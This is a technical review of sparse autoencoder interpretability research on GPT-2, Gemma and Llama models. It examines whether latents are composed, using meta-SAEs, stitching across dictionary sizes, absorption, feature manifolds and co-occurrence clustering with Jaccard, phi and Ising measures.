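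The more decisive control uses features known to be atomic. In synthetic data, researchers can plant independent features and give some of them similar directions without any shared part. A meta-SAE trained on those directions should reconstruct them poorly if it detects composition, but well if it only detects similarity. Researchers can also add latents that are sums of planted features, to test whether the meta-SAE finds the right parts. If it explained about 55% of the variance in both cases, the GPT-2 result would be weak evidence about atomicity. If it clearly distinguished the two cases, a similar success on GPT-2 would be strong evidence of composition, although showing that the model uses the parts would still require an intervention.

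Nobody appears to have published either control. Bussmann and colleagues used random directions only as parts from which the meta-SAE had to rebuild real latents. That tests whether meta-latents are better than arbitrary parts, but doesn't show whether the real latents have parts at all. Levinson compared joint training with and without the penalty on decomposable latents, which shows that the penalty causes the changes he measured. He did not run the meta-SAE on a dictionary of known atoms, so he uses it as a measure of atomicity without testing it.

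## Does a larger dictionary find new features or recombine old ones?

Meta-SAEs are used to look for the parts of latents within a single dictionary. If the sparsity penalty favours composed latents, comparing dictionaries of different sizes should also reveal them, because a wider dictionary has room for more combinations. Leask and colleagues started from two findings at Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues had seen broad latents split into narrower ones, and a later project found that a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent. The extra latents rework information the smaller dictionary already has in the first case and add new information in the second. SAE stitching, which Bussmann and Leask first described in a July 2024 post, tests which case applies to each latent of the larger SAE.

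### Adding one latent at a time

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum with one term per latent, so researchers can mix terms from two SAEs trained on the same activations. If $A$ is the set of latents taken from the smaller SAE and $B$ the set taken from the larger one, the stitched reconstruction is

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \alpha\,\mathbf{b}_0 + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{b}_1 + \sum_{i \in A} f_{0,i}(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_{0,i} + \sum_{j \in B} f_{1,j}(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_{1,j}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{|A|}{|A|+|B|}$$

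Here $\mathbf{b}_0$ and $\mathbf{b}_1$ are the two decoder biases. Their weighting hardly matters, because the biases of the GPT-2 SAEs are almost identical. Each latent keeps its own encoder weights, so it fires on the same tokens as before.

The basic test adds a single latent from the larger SAE to the smaller one and measures the mean squared error (MSE) on text. If the error falls, the smaller SAE was missing information that the latent adds. If it rises, the stitched SAE represents the same information twice.

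One latent in a 1,536-latent SAE for GPT-2 small fires on "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the 768-latent SAE respond to "suggest" or "note" (cosine similarity 0.35), "surely" or "no doubt" (0.30) and "protect" or "security" (0.30). The smaller SAE's error is 0.77 higher than the larger one's on tokens where the latent is active, compared with 0.48 higher where it is inactive, so the smaller SAE does especially badly on this phrase.

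A short calculation gives the exact condition for an improvement. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the part of the activation vector that the smaller SAE fails to reconstruct, and let the new latent have activation $f$ and a direction $\mathbf{d}$ of length 1. Ignoring the small change in bias, adding it changes the average squared error by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[f^2 - 2f\,\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r}\right]$$

If the smaller SAE already captures a share $s$ of the squared length of what the latent would add, the change is $f^2(2s-1)$, which is negative only if $s$ is below one half. The test therefore detects latents whose contribution is mostly missing from the smaller SAE, even if they aren't entirely new.

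### Novel latents and reconstruction latents

Testing every combination of latents would take too much computation, so Leask and colleagues sort them by direction. For each latent $i$ of the larger SAE, they find its closest match in the smaller one and call the latent novel if

$$\max_j \cos(\mathbf{d}_{1,i}, \mathbf{d}_{0,j}) < \theta$$

The rest are reconstruction latents. The threshold $\theta$ is 0.7 for the GPT-2 SAEs. Bussmann and Leask called this choice somewhat arbitrary, but it lies near the point where most latents stop lowering the error and start raising it. Of the 1,536 latents in their first comparison, 657 had no match above 0.7 in the 768-latent SAE. Adding each latent separately gave these results:

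| Latents of the 1,536-latent SAE | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (879) | 281 | 598 |

The calculation above may explain why the change comes near 0.7. If only the closest match contributes to what the smaller SAE captures, the share $s$ is the square of the cosine similarity, so it reaches one half when the similarity is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

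The rule is much better at identifying latents that lower the error than latents that don't, since almost a third of the reconstruction latents also lower it. Some of these may only be making up for activations that the L1 penalty has weakened.

The researchers lowered the threshold to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, one with 16,384 latents and the other with 32,768. A single match at 0.4 captures only 16% of a direction's squared length, so several latents in the smaller SAE probably together represent one latent in the larger SAE.

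This makes the rule unreliable for studying composition, because a composed latent can count as novel. A latent that combines three perpendicular features of equal strength has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the smaller SAE had all three. The Einstein latent, the best-known example of a composed latent, would also count as novel, since its closest match in the 3,072-latent SAE has a similarity of 0.39. Measuring the error directly is safer, because a combination that the smaller SAE already reconstructs well would raise the error.

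### How incomplete are the small dictionaries?

The stitching results are good evidence that small SAEs leave information out. Adding all 657 novel latents cuts the 768-latent SAE's error by almost 10%, while the full 1,536-latent SAE's error is 18% lower. *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, a workshop version of the work, also includes SAEs for Pythia-410M and finds the same two kinds of latent.

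*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach et al., 2025) repeated the test with a much larger difference in width. It added latents from a 65,536-latent SAE to a 4,096-latent one and classified them by their effect on the error instead of by cosine similarity. For BatchTopK SAEs, 73.8% of the added latents lowered the error. The comparable figure for the first GPT-2 pair, in which the larger SAE was only twice as wide, is 59%, counting both kinds of latent.

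Wang and colleagues also tested two designs that train shorter versions of the dictionary along with the full one. In a Matryoshka SAE, 52.7% of latents lowered the error, and in their own ordered SAE, 33.8% did. They take this as a sign that the small dictionaries are more complete. However, 35.9% of the Matryoshka latents had no effect, partly because many never fired in the limited sample of text. When latents with no effect are excluded, 82% of the Matryoshka latents lowered the error, slightly more than the 78% for BatchTopK. Only the ordered SAE is still clearly lower, at 34%.

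Widening an SAE does not seem to remove all of its error. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, compared Gemma Scope SAEs of many widths and found that the tokens larger ones reconstruct poorly are mostly the same as for smaller ones. They divided each SAE's error into a linear part, which a linear function of the activation vector can predict, and a nonlinear remainder. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as width increased at a fixed L0. If that trend continues, even a very wide SAE will be incomplete. Engels and colleagues infer that features the SAE has not yet learned lie in the linear part, and that the nonlinear part may be something that wider SAEs will not learn.

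### Swapping latents, and what happens to L0

Reconstruction latents overlap with ones already in the smaller SAE, so Leask and colleagues swap them in. They build a graph that connects each latent in the smaller SAE to every latent in the larger SAE whose cosine similarity with it exceeds the threshold. They then swap each connected group as a unit, replacing the smaller SAE's latents with the larger SAE's. One small-SAE latent connected to several large-SAE latents is ordinary feature splitting, but a large-SAE latent connected to several small-SAE latents may be composed.

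The researchers moved from 768 latents to 1,536, 3,072, 6,144 and finally 12,288. In each of these four transitions, they first added the novel latents, which raised L0, and then made the swaps, which lowered it on average.

According to the paper's main text, additions and swaps both improve reconstruction on average, but according to a caption in its appendix, swaps generally increase the error. The earlier post describes most swaps as increasing the error *individually*, which likely explains the difference, because the whole series can still reduce it. The error is roughly 2.45 after the additions in the first transition and 2.22 for the full 1,536-latent SAE, so if the path ends at that SAE, the later steps together must lower the error. One plausible reason is that the added latents partly duplicate old ones that the swaps later remove.

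L0 rises only from 35.2 in the 768-latent SAE to 39.5 in the larger one, but this net change combines a larger increase with a decrease. Bussmann and Leask give an L0 of 53.1 for a hybrid of 1,425 latents, made up of the original 768 and the 657 novel ones. The novel latents therefore add about 18 active latents per token. Replacing the original 768 latents with the 879 reconstruction latents then reduces the number active among them from about 35 to about 22.

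Splitting alone would not produce that saving if exactly one narrow latent fired wherever the broad one used to. Composition would produce it, because one latent would replace several. But novel latents can also produce it by making old ones unnecessary. For example, a small SAE might approximate "make sure" by using its "suggest", "surely" and "protect" latents together, and a larger SAE with a dedicated "make sure" latent would no longer need them there. Since the saving could come from composition, novel latents or both, it is not a measure of composition.

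The eight GPT-2 SAEs, all trained with the same sparsity penalty, do not become sparser overall:

| Dictionary size | L0 | Error (MSE) | Fall in error from previous size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | – |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 15% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 14% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 9% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 6% |

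From 3,072 latents upwards, L0 stays between 42 and 44 while the error falls by 40%. If wider SAEs only merged pairs of latents, L0 should fall. But an SAE that merges "blue" and "square" into one latent can activate another for something it previously left out, which keeps L0 level and lowers the error. New features that replace poor approximations would have the same effect, so L0 and the error can't show whether wider SAEs find new features or recombine old ones.

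Bussmann and Leask also built "Frankenstein SAEs" by collecting novel latents from SAEs of successive sizes, without swapping any, and then retraining the decoder. One with 40,214 latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. However, these hybrids use many more active latents. The hybrid with 10,485 latents had an L0 of 109.7, compared with about 44 for the ordinary SAE with 12,288. One reader advised judging error and L0 together, since a weaker sparsity penalty also lowers error. The same caution applies to the 10% improvement from novel latents, which comes with a 51% rise in L0.

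### Latents that match several smaller ones

Leask and colleagues found that some reconstruction latents have a high cosine similarity to more than one latent of the smaller SAE. They describe these latents as interpolations or compositions, and this observation led them to meta-SAEs.

The threshold makes such matches hard to achieve. If two latents of the smaller SAE are perpendicular, a latent with a similarity of at least 0.7 to both has at least 98% of its squared length in their plane, so it must be almost exactly their sum, with nearly equal weights. No latent can match three perpendicular latents, because the squared similarities would add up to more than 1. A match with three or more therefore means that some of the matched latents resemble each other, and the larger SAE's latent may lie among several similar directions instead of joining separate concepts. The rule also misses unequal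 combinations, such as 0.9 of one feature and 0.4 of another. The number of multiple matches is therefore a poor estimate of how common composition is, and could be too high or too low.

A more detailed example comes from the original meta-SAE post. The researchers trained one meta-SAE on the decoder directions of all eight GPT-2 SAEs together, so that the same meta-latents could describe latents from every width. In the 24,576-latent SAE, a latent for the word "talk" uses a single meta-latent, for talking and speaking. In the 49,152-latent SAE it splits into seven latents, of which the post lists six. All six keep the "talking" meta-latent, and five add others:

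| Latent in the wider SAE | Additional meta-latents |
|---|---|
| "talk" as a noun | Verbs used as nouns; conversation, discussion or interview |
| "talk" at the start of a sentence | Verbs in the imperative |
| "talk" in phrases such as "let's talk about" | "Let's" or "I want to"; regarding a topic |
| "talk" | None |
| "talking" as an adjective, as in "talking point" | Verbs used as adjectives; explicit language |
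| "talking" or "chatting" | Conversation, discussion or interview |

The additional parts are more interesting than the shared "talking" part, which any group of similar latents could have. "Verbs used as nouns" became a meta-latent because it helps reconstruct latents for other words too, so the wider SAE seems to combine a word with a grammatical role that recurs elsewhere. A stronger test would check whether the difference between the noun and verb latents for "talk" points in the same direction as the difference for "walk". It is harder to explain why the "talking point" latent has a part for explicit language.

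The researchers suspected that their training set partly produced this pattern. It contained 195,840 decoder directions, and a direction that appears in SAEs of several sizes is counted several times. Training therefore favors giving a latent like the broad "talk" one its own meta-latent, whether or not it is simpler. Latents from smaller SAEs used fewer meta-latents on average, but this bias would produce the same result. Repeating the analysis with equal weight for each distinct direction would help to distinguish the bias from a real difference in simplicity.

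The evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete therefore comes from measured changes in reconstruction, while the evidence for composition still comes from similarity between directions, as it did with meta-SAEs.

### Why splitting need not reflect the model

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any dictionary minimising the usual L1 loss must satisfy, assuming an ideal encoder. One condition rules out any latent that fires only when another particular latent is also firing.

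A small adjustment shows why. Suppose a "digits in base64" latent with activation $z_c$ fires only alongside a general "base64" latent. Mix a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the general direction into the specific one, and reduce the general latent's activation by $\varepsilon z_c$. The reconstruction is exactly the same. If the angle between the original directions is $\phi$, then after rescaling the specific direction to length 1, the total activation changes by approximately

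$$-\varepsilon z_c\,(1 - \cos\phi)$$

This is negative unless the two directions are identical, so the loss falls whenever they differ. Repeating the adjustment moves more of "base64" into the specific latent, until the general latent stops activating on at least some strings of digits.

This is absorption, and it would happen even if the model represented both "base64" and "digits in base64". Feature splitting is therefore no evidence that the model itself lacks a hierarchy, as Dorrell points out. Absorption could also explain why the narrower "talk" latents keep the "talking" part.

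Dorrell also shows that an extremely wide dictionary refines its categories until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent. The proof covers dictionaries with at least $N(N+1)/2$ latents, where $N$ is the number of activation vectors. The GPT-2 SAEs were trained on 300 million tokens, so the threshold for them would be about $4.5 \times 10^{16}$ latents. Real dictionaries are far smaller, but the proof undermines the expectation that more width eventually leads to a final list of features.

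### Curved features

Extra latents might also represent finer slices of a feature that the smaller SAE already captures. This can happen when the feature is a curve or surface, often called a manifold, instead of a single direction. One example is the circle formed by the days of the week.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a choice of how many latents to spend on each feature. If feature $i$ occurs with frequency $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ of the $N$ latents, the SAE minimises

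$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that feature when it occurs. A feature with a single direction needs one latent, so extra latents go to new features in order of frequency. A curved feature can keep absorbing latents, each covering a smaller region.

Michaud and colleagues assume that $p_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on each feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the number grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents would find about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single common curved feature and otherwise simple features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

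It is unclear whether real SAEs are in this situation, and Michaud and colleagues leave the question open. When the toy data varied in intensity as well as position, which they consider more realistic, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. In Gemma Scope SAEs, few latents had a near-identical neighbour, although densely covered curves should produce many. The value of $\alpha$ is also uncertain. Michaud and colleagues estimated it at 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly latent frequencies decline with rank, with slopes of −0.57 and −0.74. But under their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would imply a negative $\alpha$.

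Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for curved features in Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* They trained five kinds of SAE on one layer and examined concepts such as weekdays, years, colours and temperature. The SAEs used more latents than a concept's curve had dimensions, and many of these latents fired on only part of the curve, which they call dilution. In the most compact solution, a few latents would span the whole curve and fire together at every point on it. To represent years, most SAEs had latents for the final digit, which fired every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. This looks more like a compositional code than a set of composed latents for individual years.

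Dilution complicates the search for novel latents. A latent that covers a poorly reconstructed stretch of a known curve would lower the error and count as novel, even though the smaller SAE already partly represents the concept. Comparing decoder directions may not reveal this overlap. Bhalla and colleagues took three latents for each of three concepts and tested which similarity measures grouped them correctly. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed, while measures based on which latents fire together worked best. The test covered only nine latents, but Leask and colleagues use cosine similarity to decide which latents are new and which to swap.

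## How often do latents fire together?

One way to look for compositional codes is to count which latents fire on the same token. Unlike meta-SAEs and stitching, this method does not depend on comparing decoder directions.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom counted how often latents fire together in two models in December 2024. For GPT-2 small they used SAEs at layers 0 and 8, and at layer 8 they compared seven widths from 768 to 49,152 latents. For Gemma-2-2B they used Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 0, 12, 18 and 21.

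### From firing counts to clusters

The method has five steps.

1. Run text through the model and record which latents fire on each token. The sample was 2.048 million tokens, in batches of 4,096. For GPT-2 small, a latent normally counted as active only if its activation was above 1.5, which reduces noise.
2. For each pair of latents, count the tokens on which both fire. If latents $i$ and $j$ fire on shares $p(i)$ and $p(j)$ of the tokens and are independent, they should fire together on a share $p(i) \cdot p(j)$.
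3. Turn each count into a Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both latents fire divided by the number on which at least one does.
4. Draw a graph in which each latent is a node and each Jaccard similarity is the weight of an edge. At this stage the graph has a very large number of weak edges.
5. Delete all edges below a threshold, and search for a threshold at which the largest connected group has no more than 200 latents.

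The remaining groups are the clusters, and a latent with no edges left is isolated. Two latents can belong to the same cluster without firing together if a chain of other latents connects them.

Many of Gemma's latents fire on the token that marks the beginning of a text. This shared firing pushed the threshold very high, so Clarke and colleagues ignored this and all other special tokens when analyzing Gemma. The GPT-2 SAEs did not have this problem because their training data did not include the token.

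### Jaccard and phi on a million tokens

The choice of score has a large effect on which pairs stand out. Levinson uses the phi coefficient instead of Jaccard similarity. If latents $i$ and $j$ fire on $n_i$ and $n_j$ of $N$ tokens, and together on $n_{ij}$, the two scores are

$$J = \frac{n_{ij}}{n_i + n_j - n_{ij}}, \qquad \phi = \frac{N n_{ij} - n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i(N-n_i)\,n_j(N-n_j)}}$$

Phi is the ordinary correlation between two on/off variables. It is zero for independent latents, however often each one fires. The table compares the scores for three pairs in a sample of one million tokens. It also includes the overlap coefficient, which is the share of the rarer latent's tokens on which the other latent also fires.

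| Pair | Expected together | Observed together | Jaccard | Phi | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both fire on 10,000 tokens | 100 | 2,000 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| One fires on 1,000 tokens, always inside the other's 100,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Both fire on 300,000 tokens, independently | 90,000 | 90,000 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.30 |

The second pair could be "digits in base64" and "base64". The specific latent never fires without the general one, but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.01. Their phi is only 0.09, even though that is the highest value possible for two latents with these frequencies. The latents in the third pair are unrelated, but their Jaccard similarity is higher than that of the first pair, whose latents fire together 20 times as often as chance predicts.

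Clarke and colleagues chose Jaccard similarity partly to discount pairs in which one latent fires on every token where the other fires. This suits a search for groups of latents with similar roles, but it also discounts general-specific pairs, which matter for composition because the specific latent can absorb the general feature. By Dorrell's argument, a specific latent that still fires only alongside the general one is a case of incomplete absorption. A search based on Jaccard similarity would probably leave both latents isolated.

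### Most latents are isolated

Clarke and colleagues found that the rates at which pairs of latents fire together vary more widely than they would if latents fired independently, with many pairs below the expected rate and a smaller number above it. They conclude that most latents are independent and that a small fraction form clusters.

A second count supports the idea that clusters are a minority. The researchers treated each cluster as one unit, active whenever any of its members was. In the Gemma SAEs, the average number of active units was close to the average number of active latents. It would have been much lower if the latents active on a token mostly came from the same few clusters.

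But isolated latents are not necessarily independent. A latent is isolated if all its Jaccard similarities are below the threshold, and two such latents can still depend strongly on each other, as the second pair in the table shows.

In 2026, Levinson measured phi on a larger scale, using 35 million tokens and all of the roughly 209 million pairs in a 20,480-latent BatchTopK SAE for GPT-2 large. Levinson gave each latent its own threshold, set so that it fired about as often as it had under BatchTopK. The average absolute value of phi was about 0.0023. Phi was negative for 75.7% of pairs and had a median of about −0.0005, while the most strongly linked pairs reached about 0.13.

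Even phi values this close to zero can reflect large differences in how often rare latents fire together. An average latent in this SAE fires on about 0.3% of tokens. If two such latents have a phi of 0.13, each fires on about 13% of the tokens where the other fires, more than 40 times the chance rate. If they never fire together, phi is only −0.003. The median could therefore be near zero even if many pairs never fire together.

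### Clusters shrink as dictionaries grow

In both models, the average rate of co-occurrence fell steadily as the dictionary grew. This would happen even if latents became no more independent. If $k$ of an SAE's $m$ latents are active on every token, the average pair fires together on a share of tokens equal to

$$\frac{k(k-1)}{m(m-1)}$$

The formula does not depend on which latents fire together. In the GPT-2 SAEs, the number of active latents above the cut-off levelled off at around 30 as width increased. With $k = 30$ for both the narrowest and widest SAEs, a pair would fire together on about 3,000 tokens of the sample on average in the 768-latent SAE, and on less than one token on average in the 49,152-latent SAE. The sample is too small to tell whether a typical pair in the widest SAE is independent or mutually exclusive, because either would usually give a count at or near zero.

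Comparing observed with expected rates is more informative, because the expected rate also falls as SAEs get wider. Clarke and colleagues found that pairs of latents that fire together more often than expected were also less common in wider SAEs. Clusters were smaller too, and a smaller fraction of latents belonged to one, although that fraction eventually levelled off.

The cluster sizes are harder to compare because the researchers reset the threshold for each SAE. An edge kept in one SAE might be removed in another, even with the same Jaccard similarity. The limit of 200 latents is also 26% of the smallest GPT-2 dictionary but only 0.4% of the largest. A smaller average cluster could therefore reflect a stricter threshold as well as weaker co-occurrence.

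Keeping a fixed share of latent pairs also creates a bias, because it makes wider dictionaries look more connected. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) keeps the top 1% of pairs, ranked by how much information one latent's firing gives about the other's, then uses a standard algorithm to find densely connected communities. This produced 814 clusters of at least four latents. The same 1% rule would leave each latent in an average of about 8 pairs in a 768-latent SAE and about 490 in one with 49,152. A fairer comparison would keep pairs whose rate of firing together exceeds chance by at least the same factor at every width, and would repeat the clustering after shuffling each latent's firing across tokens.

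Clusters in Gemma also became smaller as L0 fell. The layer 12 SAEs with about 16,000 latents have L0 values from 22 to 445, which correspond to roughly 230 and 99,000 co-occurring pairs on a typical token. This difference in the number of pairs must explain some of the effect. Some could also arise because too low an L0 can make latents mix correlated features, so a low rate of co-occurrence doesn't show that each latent represents a single feature.

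### Better separation or more combinations?

Clarke and colleagues find the effect of width reassuring because it suggests that finer latents fire more independently and that people can interpret them one at a time. But they also note that co-occurrence could fall because a larger dictionary combines two features into one latent. For example, a small SAE might have a "red" latent and a "circle" latent, while a larger one has room for a "red circle" latent.

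The first pair in the table shows why we cannot use firing counts to decide between these explanations. Suppose its latents are "blue" and "square", and a wider SAE adds a "blue square" latent that fires on the 2,000 shared tokens in their place. "Blue" and "square" now fire on 8,000 tokens each and "blue square" on 2,000. The dictionary has become more composed, but all three latents look isolated because no two of them fire together.

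Now suppose the 2,000 tokens contained some other feature instead of blue squares. The small SAE had no latent for that feature and approximated it with its two nearest latents, as a small SAE might do for "make sure". The wider SAE adds the missing latent, and the counts are again 8,000, 8,000 and 2,000, with no overlap. This time the wider dictionary does separate its features better.

Clarke and colleagues suggest checking whether clusters that look compositional become rarer in larger SAEs, to test whether co-occurrence reflects the limits of small SAEs instead of composition in the model. But the clusters should become rarer under either explanation, so labelled examples would be a better test. If the "blue" latent in a larger SAE no longer activates on tokens known to involve blue squares, that SAE has composed the two features. Chanin and colleagues used labelled examples to find that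 a "starts with S" latent does not activate on "short".

Peng and colleagues found some evidence for better separation when they trained SAEs of many widths on two embedding models. In SAEs with about 4,000 latents, about 70% of the latents had matches in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents. They also looked for latents at each level of three hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species). At every level, one of the two widest SAEs recovered the most. Some general latents became harder to find at medium widths but returned at larger ones.

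A dictionary that replaced simple latents with combinations would not show this pattern. But a "blue" latent can have a match in every larger SAE and still stop firing on combinations that have their own latents. If the widest SAEs keep general and specific latents active together, Jaccard similarity would understate how often these pairs co-occur.

### Latents that fire on 10 to 50% of tokens

A few latents fire on so many tokens that they overlap with almost every other latent. A latent that fires on 40% of tokens will, by chance alone, fire on about 40% of any other latent's tokens. Clarke and colleagues noticed that the latents with the most edges in their graphs resembled the directions GPT-2 uses for a token's position in the text.

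In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents, which they define as those that fire on more than 10% of tokens, are a side effect of training. Using an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, they removed the space spanned by its dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense latents. Removing the space spanned by an equal number of other latents did not have this effect, and the result was the same at two dictionary sizes. The dense latents therefore reflect something in the model's activations.

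Some dense latents track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. Others mark content words such as nouns and verbs, affect how certain the model's prediction is, or make next tokens that start with a particular letter more likely. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE's activations cannot be negative, so it needs two latents to represent both ends of a line. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, a 2025 workshop abstract, reports that most latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens have such a partner and never fire together with it. If each partner fires on 30% of tokens, they would overlap on 9% of tokens if they were independent. Because they never overlap, their phi coefficient is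 −0.43. Some pairs that co-occur less than chance may therefore be two halves of one feature.

Dense latents from different pairs do fire together extremely often. Sun and colleagues note that an SAE may then learn directions that span the right space but don't match the model's own features, because rotated directions can also reconstruct the activations. The workshop abstract supports this concern, reporting that SAEs with different random starting weights found the same space but different dense latents.

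Changing the sparsity penalty can remove most dense latents. An L0 penalty is the same for one latent that fires on half of all tokens as for 50 latents that fire on 1% each. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a penalty term that grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency. In JumpReLU SAEs with about 131,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B, this largely eliminated the latents that fire most often but made reconstruction slightly worse. However, the researchers were unsure whether the added term improves the dictionary or just splits each dense latent into several rarer ones that are equally hard to interpret.

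### Correlations in the text

Latents can also fire together because the things they respond to occur together in the text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) searches for such links. Its score is the logarithm of the observed co-occurrence rate divided by the expected rate, scaled so that the maximum is 1. The first two pairs in the table would score 0.48 and 0.33, so this score hides general-specific pairs much less than Jaccard similarity does. In a collection of online comments, latents for offensive language co-occurred with latents for race, gender and religion. This reflects the content of the comments and does not make any of those latents part of another.

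Latents can also fire together because they are near-duplicates. In an SAE for the image model CLIP, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) found about 1,700 latents with a Jaccard similarity above 0.5 to their closest sibling in a hierarchy of latents, and treated them as potentially redundant.

How often latents fire together also depends on how close in the text two firings must be to count as simultaneous. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) counted latents as co-occurring if both fired within the same block of 256 tokens. "Einstein" and "physics" latents would then count as a pair even if they never fire on the same word, so the method groups latents by topic. One group was mainly active on code and mathematics. Of five co-occurrence scores, phi produced the groups that best matched the latents' decoder directions, so co-occurrence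 and similarity of direction are not fully independent evidence.

To separate latents that jointly represent something from latents whose topics happen to be correlated, Bhalla and colleagues use an Ising model, a tool from physics for systems of interacting on/off units. With $s_i = 1$ if latent $i$ fires and $s_i = -1$ if it does not, the probability of a firing pattern is

$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

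Here $J_{ij}$ is a coupling between two latents, not their Jaccard similarity. The terms $h_i$ account for how often each latent fires, so a dense latent does not automatically seem connected to everything. Each coupling measures the link between two latents after accounting for all the others. If "blue" and "square" each fire often with "toy" but are otherwise unrelated, their links to "toy" can account for their overlap, leaving the coupling between them near zero. Latents that cover different stretches of the same curved feature get negative couplings because they rarely fire together.

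The couplings were among the best measures in the earlier nine-latent test, but they still reflect direct correlations in the text. If most blue things in the training data were square, "blue" and "square" would have a positive coupling even if the model represented them separately. To rule that out, researchers would need text in which colour and shape vary independently.

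## What do groups of co-occurring latents represent?

Some clusters of latents that fire together are explained by shared topics or near-duplicate latents, but there are at least three more interesting explanations. Two features may both be present, as with "blue" and "square". The latents may be pieces of one feature that has a range of values, such as position in a string. Or the model may not have resolved which of two meanings a word has, with a latent active for each. Only the first of these three is a compositional code. Clarke and colleagues examined individual clusters and classified many of them as composition or ambiguity.

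### From a cluster to a map

To study a cluster, they searched text for tokens that activate its latents. For each token they recorded only the activations of the cluster's latents, so a cluster of five latents gives five numbers per token. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which these lists of numbers vary most. Plotting the tokens along two or three of those directions gives a map.

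This is a map of latent activations, not of the model's activation space. Each latent has its own axis at right angles to the rest, even if two latents have nearly the same decoder direction. Suppose seven latents each fire at strength 1 for a different day of the week. Every pair of days is then equally far apart. In the model's activation space, the distances depend on the decoder directions, so neighbouring days can be closer together than other pairs.

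The shape of such a map is weak evidence on its own. If three latents mostly fire alone, their tokens spread out along three axes, and the plot looks like a triangle or a star with one latent at each tip, even if the latents are unrelated. The better evidence is which texts appear at each position, especially between the tips.

Clarke and colleagues chose their examples by eye. In Gemma-2-2B, they looked through clusters of five to seven latents for ones with a clear meaning. They found Gemma's clusters generally less interpretable than GPT-2's. Their examples therefore show what clusters can represent, but not how often they do so. They also did not test how changing the latents' activations affects the model's output.

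### A hub that looks like "Tuesday"

In layer 0 of GPT-2 small, eight latents for days of the week form a cluster. Seven of them respond to one day each. GPT-2 has separate tokens for a day's name with and without a space before it. The latent for that day fires on both tokens, while the eighth latent fires only when there is no space, about as strongly as the day's latent. In the co-occurrence graph, the eighth latent is a hub connected to the seven day latents.

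Viewed alone, the hub looks like a second "Tuesday" latent because it activates mainly on Tuesday tokens. We can see its role only by looking at which other latents fire with it. The spokes make sense individually, and Clarke and colleagues found that most latents in their clusters do too.

Eight latents cover 14 combinations of day and spacing here, so this is a compositional code. But the hub for missing spaces applies only to days. Months have a different one, and other hubs in the same layer separate "-ise" from "-ize", "-ist" from "-ism" and "German" from "Germans". The weekday hub therefore seems to combine "day of the week" with "no space", which would make it a composed latent within a compositional code.

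The hub is probably also why this cluster exists. A token names only one day, so the spokes are unlikely to fire together, and without the hub they might all be isolated. The SAE also has a latent for May, but it is isolated rather than part of the month cluster, perhaps because "May" is also a verb.

On the map, the days form rings in calendar order. This is unlikely to be chance, since seven days can form 360 different rings. Clarke and colleagues attribute the order to the latents' directions, but the method they describe does not use decoder directions. The order would have to come from latents firing weakly on neighbouring days, or from plotting reconstructed vectors instead of latent activations.

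### Between "some of" and "all of"

A cluster in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. Its hub, a "one of" latent, is active in every case. The other latents combine as follows:

| Phrase | Latents active with the hub |
|---|---|
| "some of" | "some of" |
| "many of" | "some of", and "all of" more weakly |
| "almost all of" | "all of", and "some of" more weakly |
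| "all of" | "all of" |
| "both of", "each of" | "all of" and "one of" a stated number |

The phrase "most of" also activates both the "some of" and "all of" latents. Someone who knew the two latents separately could have predicted these mixtures, including the effect of their relative strength.

Clarke and colleagues count this as composition, but it looks more like a single scale of quantity with a latent near each end. "Many" lies between "some" and "all", and one latent weakens as the other strengthens, whereas a blue square is both blue and square.

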